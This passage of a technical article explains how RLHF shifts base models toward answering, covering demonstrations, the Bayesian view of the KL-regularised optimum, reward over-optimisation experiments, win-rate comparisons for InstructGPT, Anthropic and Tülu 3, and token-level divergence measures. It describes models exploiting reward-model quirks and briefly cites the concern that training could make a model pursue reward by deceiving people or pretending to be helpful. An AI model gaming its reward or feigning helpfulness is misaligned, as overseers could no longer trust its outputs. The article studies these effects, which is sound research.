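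Demonstrations don't have this limitation. A person writes the text, and training on it raises its probability, however low it was. If demonstration tuning raises the completion's probability from 0.001 to 0.2, the completion will appear at least once in nine samples 87% of the time, and rankings can then raise its probability further. This is one reason developers usually begin with demonstrations.

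An experiment by Mukobi and colleagues supports this order. They applied PPO to LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, and to a version they had first tuned on 12,379 demonstrations. PPO raised the tuned model's reward considerably but did not significantly raise the base model's. Coverage is probably only part of the explanation, because SuperHF did raise the reward of the same base model. Better completions must therefore have been among the base model's samples, but PPO did not make use of them. The researchers had also labelled each prompt as a human's turn in a conversation with an assistant, which makes a base model more likely to respond even before PPO.

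Even a base model usually gives a plain answer to a plain question more often than once in a thousand completions. The limit matters more for completions that web text rarely contains, such as a correct solution to a very hard problem.

### Training as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues argue that the formula for π* is better understood as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, a set of beliefs about what text comes next. The factor e^(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior, the prior updated on the evidence.

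To interpret this in terms of probability, they treat e^r as the chance that a completion passes some test, such as being inoffensive. This requires rewards of zero or less. Only differences between rewards matter, so we can subtract 2 from each reward in the example. With β at 1, the correct answer then passes every time, the wrong answer 13.5% of the time, the chatter 8.2% of the time and more questions 5.0% of the time. If we draw completions from the original model and discard those that fail, about 20% remain, and 74% of these are correct answers, exactly as in the optimum from the table.

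On this reading, training gives the model information about the document it is continuing, much as the heading "Frequently asked questions" does, rather than teaching it to pursue a reward. The information is that raters would like the next piece of text. The smaller β is, the more strongly this information changes the model's predictions. With no penalty, the update is infinitely strong, which again leads to distribution collapse.

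Korbak and colleagues support their view by noting that maximising the reward without a KL penalty makes models degenerate, while some methods that bring a model closer to a target distribution without reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak goes on to describe RLHF as a special case of distribution matching. One practical benefit of this view is that it separates two kinds of failure: the target distribution may be wrong because the reward is wrong, or the training may fail to reach it.

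The main objection, which concerns the second kind, is that the equivalence holds only for a policy that has reached the optimum, and real training usually stops short of it. Developers often limit the KL divergence by stopping early or relying on PPO's restriction on the size of each step. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), who discuss this objection in detail in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, don't believe the mathematical result holds for either method. Trained models also lose more variety than they would at the optimum, where completions with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as before training.

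The results of Gao and colleagues strengthen the objection. No policy can have a higher average reward than π* at the same KL divergence. But in their experiments, best-of-n reached a given reward with far less divergence than PPO, so the PPO policies cannot have been at the optimum. Most of these runs had no explicit KL penalty. Adding one raised the score from the reward model at a given divergence, which brought the policies closer to the optimum.

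Korbak and colleagues themselves mention a regularity that their account doesn't yet explain. During RLHF, the average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. There is at least a simple case in which the optimum behaves this way. If the rewards of the reference model's completions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, multiplying by e^(r/β) raises the average reward by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). Combining the two gives

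gain in reward = σ √(2 KL)

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that with normally distributed rewards no policy can gain more than this. A straight line against the square root is therefore compatible with the Bayesian reading, but it is weak evidence for that reading because a policy that gets a fixed fraction of the possible gain would also produce a straight line.

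Hubinger and colleagues use the term "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the idea that a trained model still predicts text, but on the condition that the text gets a high reward. The alternative, which worries them for safety reasons, is that training turns the model into an agent that pursues high reward, possibly by deceiving people. They consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. Even if it is true, the reward doesn't determine which condition the model has adopted. A reward for helpfulness is consistent with both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful".

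On the narrower matter of answering questions, both sides can accept that the odds formula describes which way training pushes a model. It is less reliable for predicting how far training will move a particular model.

### When a higher reward makes completions worse

The formula treats the reward as correct, but the reward model only approximates the raters' preferences. Pushing its score higher eventually makes the completions worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised model gets better scores even on new prompts, but the score no longer reflects what people want. One of his examples is a model that repeats rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them a high score.

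Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of the effect. Asking people to judge completions at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used InstructGPT's reward model instead and treated its "gold" score as the true quality of a completion. They labelled 100,000 pairs of completions, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised language models against the proxies, by PPO or best-of-n, and measured how the gold score changed.

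The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. Two formulas fit the gold score well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model, then:

best-of-n: gold reward = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d (a − b ln d)

For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For reinforcement learning, the reward declines more gradually and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), so it is unlikely that the formula merely fits the data they had already seen.

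Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times did not. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

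Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then also selects for positive noise. The gold score rises only half as much as the proxy score, but it keeps rising. For it to fall, the proxy must have some other kind of error, such as giving high scores to unusual texts that the gold model would score low.

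In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold score. The penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence. The experiments do not support this, although Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings.

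The 2022 study used GPT-3 models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends it to DPO and similar methods, and reports that DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. GPT-4 chose between the models' completions and human-written ones, and the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the resulting win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

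Aouad and colleagues addressed a question that the earlier study had left open, namely how far one can safely push with a given number of comparisons. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard, up to 300,000 comparisons, and proxies based on Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The achievable gain in gold reward grew roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. This formula explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in their results.

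Adding comparisons improves a model slowly because the gain depends on the logarithm of their number. M comparisons involve at most 2M completions, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by only about √(2 ln N) standard deviations. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the logarithm from 10.3 to 12.6, which allows about 2.3 nats more KL divergence and a gain in reward about 11% larger. Optimising beyond the allowed divergence mostly exploits the proxy's errors. As in the 2022 study, a model replaced the human raters, so neither result shows where the peak would be with human judges.

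Over-optimisation mostly affects which answers a model gives, and much less whether it answers. If a model answers with probability p, a policy that always answers but keeps the answers' relative probabilities unchanged has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from it. This is 1.6 nats if the model answers 20% of the time, and 0.1 if demonstrations have already raised the rate to 90%. Gao and colleagues started from models tuned on InstructGPT's demonstrations and went as far as 10 nats with best-of-n, so nearly all of that distance must have come from selecting among answers.

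## Measuring the shift by judging outputs

Researchers can measure the shift from continuing text to answering questions in two ways. One is the answering rate from the earlier examples, which counts good and bad answers alike. The other is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's completion to another's. The best-known results about RLHF are win rates, but they don't show whether the losing model gave a worse answer or no answer.

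Suppose that a trained model always answers, and that the base model answers with probability p. Judges prefer the trained model's answer to a mere continuation with probability a, and to an answer from the base model with probability w. Then

win rate = p × w + (1 − p) × a

The same overall win rate can mean that the base model's answers are much worse than the trained model's or slightly better, depending on how often the base model answers. Suppose the trained model wins 85% of all comparisons, and 95% of those in which the base model doesn't answer the question. If the base model always answers, the trained model wins 85% of the comparisons in which both answer, so the base model's answers are much worse. If the base model answers half the time, that figure is 75%. If it answers only 20% of the time, the figure is 45%, so its answers are slightly better than the trained model's.

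### How often base models answer

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) measured the answering rate directly by giving six base models 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Three of the models were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, including two specialised in mathematics. The others were Llama 3.1 8B and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the larger of which, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 685 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then judged whether each completion was in the form of an answer or merely continued the text, regardless of whether the mathematics was right.

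The researchers presented the questions in three ways. The first was the question alone. The second, the R1 template, describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant thinks before answering, then gives the question as the user's turn and starts the assistant's turn. The third, the Qwen-Math template, uses the markers that separate turns in Qwen's chat models and asks for step-by-step reasoning.

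The Qwen2.5 models answered the bare questions 100% of the time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, which led Liu and colleagues to call it a "nearly pure base model". The Llama and DeepSeek models all answered more often with the R1 template, much as a base model would under a heading such as "Frequently asked questions".

The Qwen result is harder to explain, because these models had officially received neither demonstration tuning nor preference training. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained them on questions joined directly to their answers. Alibaba did use question-and-answer data from chat models to pretrain the Qwen2.5 maths models. The scores on five mathematics benchmarks also fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% with bare questions, 26.5% with the Qwen-Math template, 23.8% with four worked examples in the prompt, and 0.0% with the R1 template. Worked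 examples normally help a base model, but here they lowered the score, as one would expect if the bare question was the format closest to its pretraining data. If the explanation is right, the models had in effect received demonstrations before any tuning.

The choice of template also changes how much later training seems to achieve. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller maths model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, by verifiable-reward training, in which a program checks the final answer and no human preference is involved. Given suitable training questions, its average accuracy reached about 40% with every template. Before training, it had scored 7.9% with the R1 template and 33.1% with bare questions, so the gain was about 32 points or about 7, depending on the template. The researchers say the larger gain came mostly from restoring an ability that the model already had but the unsuitable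 template had disrupted. An untuned model can look just as bad in a study of human rankings if the researchers prompt it badly.

These answering rates apply only to mathematics. A competition problem on the web often has a solution below it, so base models may well answer such problems more often than they answer a customer's request for advice. The two categories also don't fit mixed completions well, such as the one from Llama 3.1 405B Base that named the president and then other politicians. With 500 questions, the sampling error is at most about 4 percentage points, so how these borderline cases are classified could easily affect the rates more than chance does.

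### How often raters prefer the trained model

InstructGPT's main evaluation used prompts from customers with no prompts in the training data. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points. They also tested GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, a prefix containing examples that encouraged it to follow instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to this version 71% of the time, with a margin of 4 points. Two of the researchers had competed to find the best prefix, each spending an hour trying ideas on GPT-3, so the baseline was reasonably serious.

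Together, the two results give a rough idea of how often GPT-3 answered without the prefix. If the prefix made GPT-3 answer every time but did not improve its answers, w is 71%. With a again at 95%, a win rate of 85% would then mean GPT-3 answered about 42% of the prompts without the prefix. The true figure would be higher if the prefix also improved the answers, and lower if GPT-3 still sometimes failed to answer with it. The estimate is at least close to the one rate that Ouyang and colleagues report, which is that GPT-3 answered their question about a piece of code roughly half the time.

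Raters also preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training a small model on raters' preferences therefore improved their judgments of its outputs more than making the base model over a hundred times larger did.

Raters also marked which faults from a list each completion had. InstructGPT attempted the correct task more often than GPT-3, and it more often obeyed explicit constraints such as a limit of two paragraphs. The rate of attempting the correct task is the study's closest measure of how often a model answers, though it counts responses that do the wrong task as failures. On tasks where the prompt supplies all the necessary information, such as summarising a text, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions,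 InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. A higher answering rate cannot explain all of these gains, since an answer can also contain invented facts.

Another comparison separates responding to instructions from responding in a way people like. FLAN and T0 are public collections of language tasks, such as classifying a review or answering a question about a passage, each with a written instruction. Ouyang and colleagues tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0. Both copies were trained on instructions followed by responses, so they should have learned to respond. Yet raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. On a quality scale from 1 to 7, both models scored about the same as GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix, and lower than the model tuned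 on the contractors' 13,000 or so demonstrations.

The researchers attribute this partly to the choice of tasks. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also doubt that public datasets contain a wide enough variety of requests. A model trained on a million example responses can therefore still lose most comparisons, because it has learned to respond in a way that suits other tasks.

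### Dividing the credit in InstructGPT

In InstructGPT's evaluation, the models trained on rankings did best, followed by the demonstration-tuned model, GPT-3 with the prefix, and plain GPT-3. Both kinds of training helped, but it is harder to tell how much each contributed.

InstructGPT beat the demonstration-tuned model 73.4% of the time, or at odds of 2.8 to 1, and beat plain GPT-3 at odds of 5.7 to 1. If odds multiplied as in the Bradley–Terry model, the demonstration-tuned model would beat GPT-3 at odds of about 2.1 to 1, or 67% of the time. Rankings would then have contributed somewhat more to the improvement over GPT-3 than demonstrations did.

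The FLAN and T0 results allow a check on this calculation. Against the demonstration-tuned model, the FLAN model won 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%. Multiplying the odds gives InstructGPT a predicted win rate of 87% against FLAN and 88% against T0. Its actual win rates were 78% and 79%, well outside the margin of error.

Win rates need not combine this way, because they are averages over very different prompts. Suppose three models do equally well on half the prompts, while on the other half the first always beats the other two and the second always beats the third. The first then beats the second 75% of the time, and the second beats the third equally often. Multiplying the odds would give the first a 90% win rate against the third, but its actual rate is also 75%.

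For FLAN and T0, the logarithm of the actual odds is about two thirds of the logarithm of the predicted odds. If the same correction applies to GPT-3, raters would have preferred the demonstration-tuned model to it about 83% of the time, at odds of nearly 5 to 1. Demonstrations would then have made a bigger difference than rankings. The correction also puts the demonstration-tuned model slightly ahead of GPT-3 with the prefix, as the raters did, whereas simply dividing the odds puts it slightly behind. Because the correction is based on just two comparisons, the result supports only the view that demonstrations produced a large part of the shift, and perhaps most of it.

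The stages are also not fully separate, because human rankings influenced two of the baselines. Ouyang and colleagues trained the demonstration-tuned model for 16 passes through the data, although its loss on new text began to rise after the first. They did so because longer training raised both the reward model's score and people's preference for the tuned model's outputs. They used the reward model, which was trained on human rankings, to choose the final version of the tuned model and the prefix for GPT-3.

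### Rankings without demonstrations

Another way to isolate the effect of rankings is to leave out demonstrations. Ziegler and colleagues did this when they trained GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, to summarise text. They compared four versions of the model: one untuned, one tuned on human-written summaries, one trained only on 60,000 human comparisons, and one trained on both. The table gives the win rate of the version trained only on comparisons.

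| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 96% | 91% |
| Model tuned on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Model trained on both | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Training on rankings alone was thus enough to beat every version that had learned from human summaries. However, each prompt ended with "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation that often introduces a summary, so a summary was already a natural continuation for the untuned model. The experiment therefore mostly measures how good the summaries were, and to a much lesser extent whether the model wrote one.

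The last two rows also cast doubt on the raters' judgement. The raters nearly always preferred the model's summaries to those written by people, but they liked the first three sentences of the text even better. The model trained only on comparisons copied 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries from the source. When training started from the model tuned on human summaries, these figures fell to 6% and 30%.

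ROUGE, an automatic score based on how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, gave a different order. The model trained on both kinds of data came first on both datasets, and the one trained only on comparisons did worse than the one tuned on summaries. Copying did help accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model, 29 from the comparison-trained model were accurate, against 20 from the model trained on both, 19 from the one tuned on summaries and 6 from the untuned one. In these results, whether rankings can replace demonstrations depends on whether one trusts the raters, ROUGE or the accuracy check.

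Stiennon and colleagues, who used demonstrations first and then rankings, found less reason to doubt their raters. Their models, trained on Reddit posts, wrote summaries of news articles nearly as good as human-written ones, without any training on news. This suggests that the models had learned something fairly general from the rankings about what makes a good summary.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic applied rankings to general conversation without first tuning the model on a large set of demonstrations. They started with a 52-billion-parameter model that had undergone context distillation, which trains a model to produce without a prompt what it would produce after a long one. Here the prompt contained example conversations between a person and a helpful assistant.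 The researchers regard context distillation as much closer to prompting than to demonstration tuning. They consider collecting human feedback, training a preference model and reinforcement learning to be the only essential steps.

To compare models, crowdworkers chatted with two at once and chose the better response at each turn. Bai and colleagues converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess:

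win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the first model's score minus the second's. This is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%.

Crowdworkers preferred the final model's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers warn that this may not hold for real-world tasks. The experiment is strong evidence that rankings can greatly improve an assistant without thousands of written demonstrations. It is weaker evidence that rankings can turn an ordinary base model into an assistant, because the starting model had already learned to behave as if example conversations preceded each request, and so would normally have answered before any reinforcement learning.

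Bai and colleagues also tested their models on standard language benchmarks, with and without examples in the prompt. The trained models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than the corresponding base models without examples, but about the same with them. A few examples apparently gave the base models much of the benefit of training, at least on tasks scored by correct answers rather than raters' preferences.

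### What recent open models add

Developers of open models often publish results for each stage of training, which makes the stages' contributions easier to compare. The technical report for *Tülu 3*, Ai2's earlier family of models, covers demonstration tuning, DPO and verifiable-reward training. One of its benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, uses a model to compare each response with one from a fixed reference model, and the version in the report corrects the win rate for response length. Another, IFEval, uses a program to check whether a response obeys instructions such as "write exactly three paragraphs".

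| Model and benchmark | After demonstrations | After DPO | After verifiable-reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 12.4% | 33.5% | 34.5% |
| 70B, AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 26.3% | 49.6% | 49.8% |
| 405B, AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 30.4% | 49.8% | 51.4% |
| 8B, IFEval | 72.8% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| 70B, IFEval | 82.1% | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| 405B, IFEval | 82.4% | 85.0% | 86.0% |

At every model size, DPO accounts for nearly all of the increase in win rate after demonstration tuning. Its effect on IFEval is much smaller, especially for the two larger models. Preference training therefore mostly improved how a judge rated the responses, when the models could already follow most explicit instructions. DPO also lowered the 8B model's average on six safety tests from 93.1 to 87.2, and the average had fallen to 85.5 by the end of training.

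These results provide little evidence about the value of human rankings, because the preference data for *Tülu 3* was synthetic. The measurements also start after demonstration tuning, so they don't show how much that tuning changed the base model's behaviour.

Even a result for the base model would not fully settle the matter, because what Ai2 calls the base model already reflects some of the effect of demonstrations. *Olmo 3* explains that Ai2 deliberately included instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning in the model's mid-training on 100 billion tokens, to prepare it for later stages.

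*How2Everything* (2026), which tests how well models write instructions for practical tasks, shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. The smallest Olmo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, scored 1.59 after ordinary pretraining, 6.39 after mid-training and 5.96 after all further tuning. The final score was nearly four times the score before mid-training, but the demonstrations and preference training brought no gain over the mid-trained model. This is one very small model, and the benchmark measures the quality of instructions as well as whether the model writes them. The post-trained Olmo 3 32B scored 43.16, so the small model's low scores probably reflect a lack of ability more than a failure to respond.

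### Prompts, raters and judges

A win rate depends on the prompts, and the prompts used to test InstructGPT probably favoured it. Customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models, which were trained only on demonstrations, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They therefore repeated the evaluation with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, few of which contained plain instructions. The results did not change significantly, although the final InstructGPT models did slightly worse at the larger sizes. This is some of the best evidence that raters preferred InstructGPT for more than its tendency to answer.

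Anyone comparing a tuned model with its base model has to decide how to prompt the base model. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B at each stage of training and gives the base models three example responses first, because they tend to be "unstable when answering questions directly". Examples also convey a formatting style, so the researchers use two versions, one with lists and bold type and one with the same content in plain text. Giving a base model examples makes it fairer to compare its answers with a tuned model's, but it also removes much of the difference in how often the two models answer, which a study of the shift needs to measure.

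The choice of raters can distort a win rate too. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who supplied its training data. Such a test can show that the model has learned what these people prefer, but not whether their judgement is good. In their study, the raters were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy. OpenAI's announcement of the results, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), says that the models matched the raters' preferences, which did not always match the researchers' own.

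Ouyang and colleagues tested for this problem with their second group of raters, whose labels they had not used in training. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group, so the model probably had not just learned the quirks of particular people. But the test could easily have missed a bias that both groups of contractors shared.

At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, even though they had been told to reward honesty. Random errors by raters make the shift look smaller. If raters choose at random in a fifth of comparisons, a true win rate of 90% will appear as 82%. A shared preference for invented links makes the shift look larger, because training teaches the model to produce more of whatever raters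 prefer.

Raters' standards can also change over time. The differences in Elo score between Anthropic's context-distilled models were smaller than in an earlier study of similar prompted models. Bai and colleagues mainly attribute this to a change in how they sampled completions, but they also suggest that the pool of crowdworkers had changed or had become used to better models. Win rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the models are similar.

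Model judges have biases, including one toward longer answers, so AlpacaEval 2 has a length-corrected version. Even with the correction, a model with a high win rate can do poorly on other benchmarks. Among the models of around 8 billion parameters that *Tülu 3* compares, Magpie had the highest AlpacaEval 2 win rate, 49.0%, and the lowest average over all benchmarks, 49.3. It followed only 38.8% of the instructions in IFEval and solved 5.1% of the problems in MATH. *Tülu 3* notes that many of the lowest scores occur because models fail to follow the required format or make repetitive errors, so Magpie may be better at mathematics than its MATH score suggests. But a user who needed a particular format would still have had a worse experience than the win rate suggests.

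The answering rate should be less sensitive to such preferences, since a model judge can usually recognise an answer whatever its length or style. But once a model answers every question, as the Qwen2.5 models did before any official tuning, the rate cannot measure further changes in how strongly the model favours answers over other continuations.

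## Measuring the shift in token probabilities

Researchers can also measure the shift without a judge by giving a base model and its tuned version the same text and comparing their probabilities for the next token.

### Base rank

Lin and colleagues did this with Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, the version that Meta trained first on demonstrations and then on human rankings. They used the 7-billion-parameter models and 1,000 prompts, and followed these steps for each prompt.

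1. The tuned model wrote a response by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token.
2. At every position in that response, the researchers gave the base model the prompt and the tuned model's text up to that point.
3. They sorted the vocabulary by the base model's probabilities and noted where the tuned model's chosen token stood in the list. This is the token's base rank.

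Suppose the tuned model answers the question about Australia with "The capital of Australia is Canberra." When the base model predicts the first token, its input is only the question. A line break, "What" and "A" might be more probable than "The", which would give "The" a base rank of 4. After "The", "capital" is an obvious continuation, and every later token, including "Canberra", could easily have a base rank of 1.

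Lin and colleagues call a position unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is higher. On average, 77.7% of tokens were at unshifted positions, 14.5% at marginal ones and 7.8% at shifted ones. In one example, the answer was "Chihuahua", and both the name and the details of the dog's weight and length were at unshifted positions. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic. Some open a response politely ("Thank", "Hello", "Great"), some introduce a list ("Here", "including"), and "Rem" is the start of "Remember" in a closing reminder. Others belong to refusals and warnings, such as "sorry", "cannot" and "However".

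The shifts were largest near the beginning of a response. Soon after the fifth token, the average base rank fell below 5, and towards the end the base model's probability for the chosen token could come close to 100%. One would expect this from the procedure, because by the fiftieth token the base model's input already contains half an answer, and the most probable continuation is the other half. Lin and colleagues note that the base model fluently produces the answer after the words "Thank you for asking! The", and they later tested how far prompts alone could replace tuning.

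The result is good evidence that the facts in a tuned model's answers come from pretraining. It is weaker evidence that tuning changes little, because both models start from the question alone only at the first position. At every later position, they continue an answer that the tuned model has already started.

This measure also barely distinguishes a model trained on demonstrations and rankings from one trained on demonstrations alone. The researchers compared two more pairs, Llama 2 with Vicuna and the base model Mistral 7B with Mistral-Instruct. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct were tuned only on demonstrations. The researchers found that 5% to 7% of tokens shifted in all three pairs, and that similar words were among those that shifted most often.

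Base rank also doesn't measure the size of a change. If "Canberra" was already the most likely token at 40% and training raises it to 99%, its base rank is 1 and the position counts as unshifted. If the top two tokens, at 34% and 33%, swap places, the position counts as marginal even though the probabilities have barely changed.

### KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence per token

A divergence captures the size of a change. Let p be the tuned model's probabilities for the next token and q the base model's, after the same text. The KL divergence at that position is

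KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This is the formula from the training objective, applied to a single token instead of a whole completion.

In the earlier example, training with β at 0.5 raised the answering rate from 20% to 98%. Suppose the first token is either "The", which always begins an answer, or "What", which always begins another question. The KL divergence at the first position is then 0.98 ln(0.98/0.20) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.80), or 1.48 nats. Swapping the two models changes it to 2.63 nats.

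The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing both models with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

For the same first token, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.38 nats in either direction. It can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average. It also stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability, whereas KL(p ‖ q) becomes infinite if the base model gives zero probability to a token that the tuned model might write.

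KL has an advantage of its own, which is that the values for single tokens add up to the value for the whole completion. The probability of a completion y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities is a sum:

ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) = Σ ln(π(y_t | earlier tokens) / π_ref(y_t | earlier tokens))

Now average both sides over the completions that the tuned model π writes. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the models' whole completions. On the right, take one position and one particular beginning of the text. Averaging over the tuned model's choice of next token gives exactly the KL divergence at that position. Averaging again over all the beginnings that the tuned model writes gives

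KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ (average KL divergence at position t)

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Sparse but Critical*. They treat a finished completion as repeating its end marker forever, so positions after the end add nothing to the total. The beginnings must be sampled from the tuned model. If the reference model is also the base model, the total is the same quantity that the KL penalty limits during training.

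JS divergences do not add up like this. Two positions with a JS divergence of 0.38 each would total 0.76, which is more than the maximum for any two distributions, including distributions over whole completions. Meng and colleagues show that an exact sum exists for a lopsided version of JS, which replaces the weights of ½ with weights that depend, at each position, on how probable each model makes the text so far.

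### Sparse changes in training without human rankings

Most of the detailed token-level studies from 2026 examine how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics changes token probabilities. This training uses no human rankings, so the results may or may not hold for RLHF.

Meng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with two versions trained by different reinforcement learning recipes, DAPO and SimpleRL. The trained models wrote responses to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The JS divergence from the base model was near zero at over 83% of token positions for the DAPO version and over 98% for the SimpleRL version. DAPO has no KL penalty and lets each update raise a token's probability further than SimpleRL does, which is consistent with the DAPO version changing at more positions.

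So many of these divergences are zero probably in part because of how the researchers calculated them. They kept only the most probable tokens, up to a total of 70%, to match how the models sampled text. If the same token has a probability of at least 70% in both models, it is the only one kept, and the divergence is exactly zero, even if the token's probability rose from 75% to 97%. Meng and colleagues repeated the analysis with other cutoffs and with estimates of the full distributions, and the changes were still sparse, so the cutoff doesn't explain the overall result.

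At positions where the models did differ, with a JS divergence above 0.1, training had mostly reordered tokens that were already likely. The trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. The base model gave that choice a probability below 1% at only about 5% of these positions for DAPO and almost none for SimpleRL. This roughly fits the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies existing probabilities. Changes were hard to predict from the token alone. "The" was among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, yet most occurrences of "the" had a low divergence.

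Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, reversed the procedure of Lin and colleagues. They had the base model write responses to 500 competition problems and recorded which token the trained model ranked first at each position. Across four pairs of models, the trained model ranked a different token first, but one still among the base model's top five, at between 1.0% and 4.0% of positions. Its first-ranked token was outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12% of positions, or about one token in an 800-token response.

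The disagreements clustered where the base model was uncertain. Entropy, the average of −ln p over a model's choices for the next token, is zero if one token is certain and high if many are plausible. At positions where the preferred token changed, the base model's entropy was about 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) also compares a base model with a reasoning model on the base model's own text. Words used to plan the next step of a solution made up 1.9% of all tokens, but 14.1% of tokens at the 1% of positions where the two models disagreed most.

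| Comparison | Human rankings in training | Who wrote the text | Measure of agreement | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, Lin and colleagues | Yes, after demonstrations | Tuned model | Chosen token has base rank 1 | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO version, Meng and colleagues | No | Tuned model | JS divergence near zero | Over 83% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and SimpleRL version, Meng and colleagues | No | Tuned model | JS divergence near zero | Over 98% |
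| Four pairs, Akgül and colleagues | No | Base model | Same most probable token | About 96% to 99% |

The table doesn't show whether training on rankings changes more tokens than verifiable-reward training does, because the measures differ, one set of texts is chat responses and the others are mathematics, and Llama 2 Chat had also learned from demonstrations. The demonstrations may account for much of the gap. When Meng and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-32B on demonstrations instead, many more positions changed, and they were spread throughout the response. Like verifiable-reward training, reinforcement learning on human rankings trains a model on its own completions, so its changes might also be sparse, but none of these experiments tested that.

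### When the first token decides the rest

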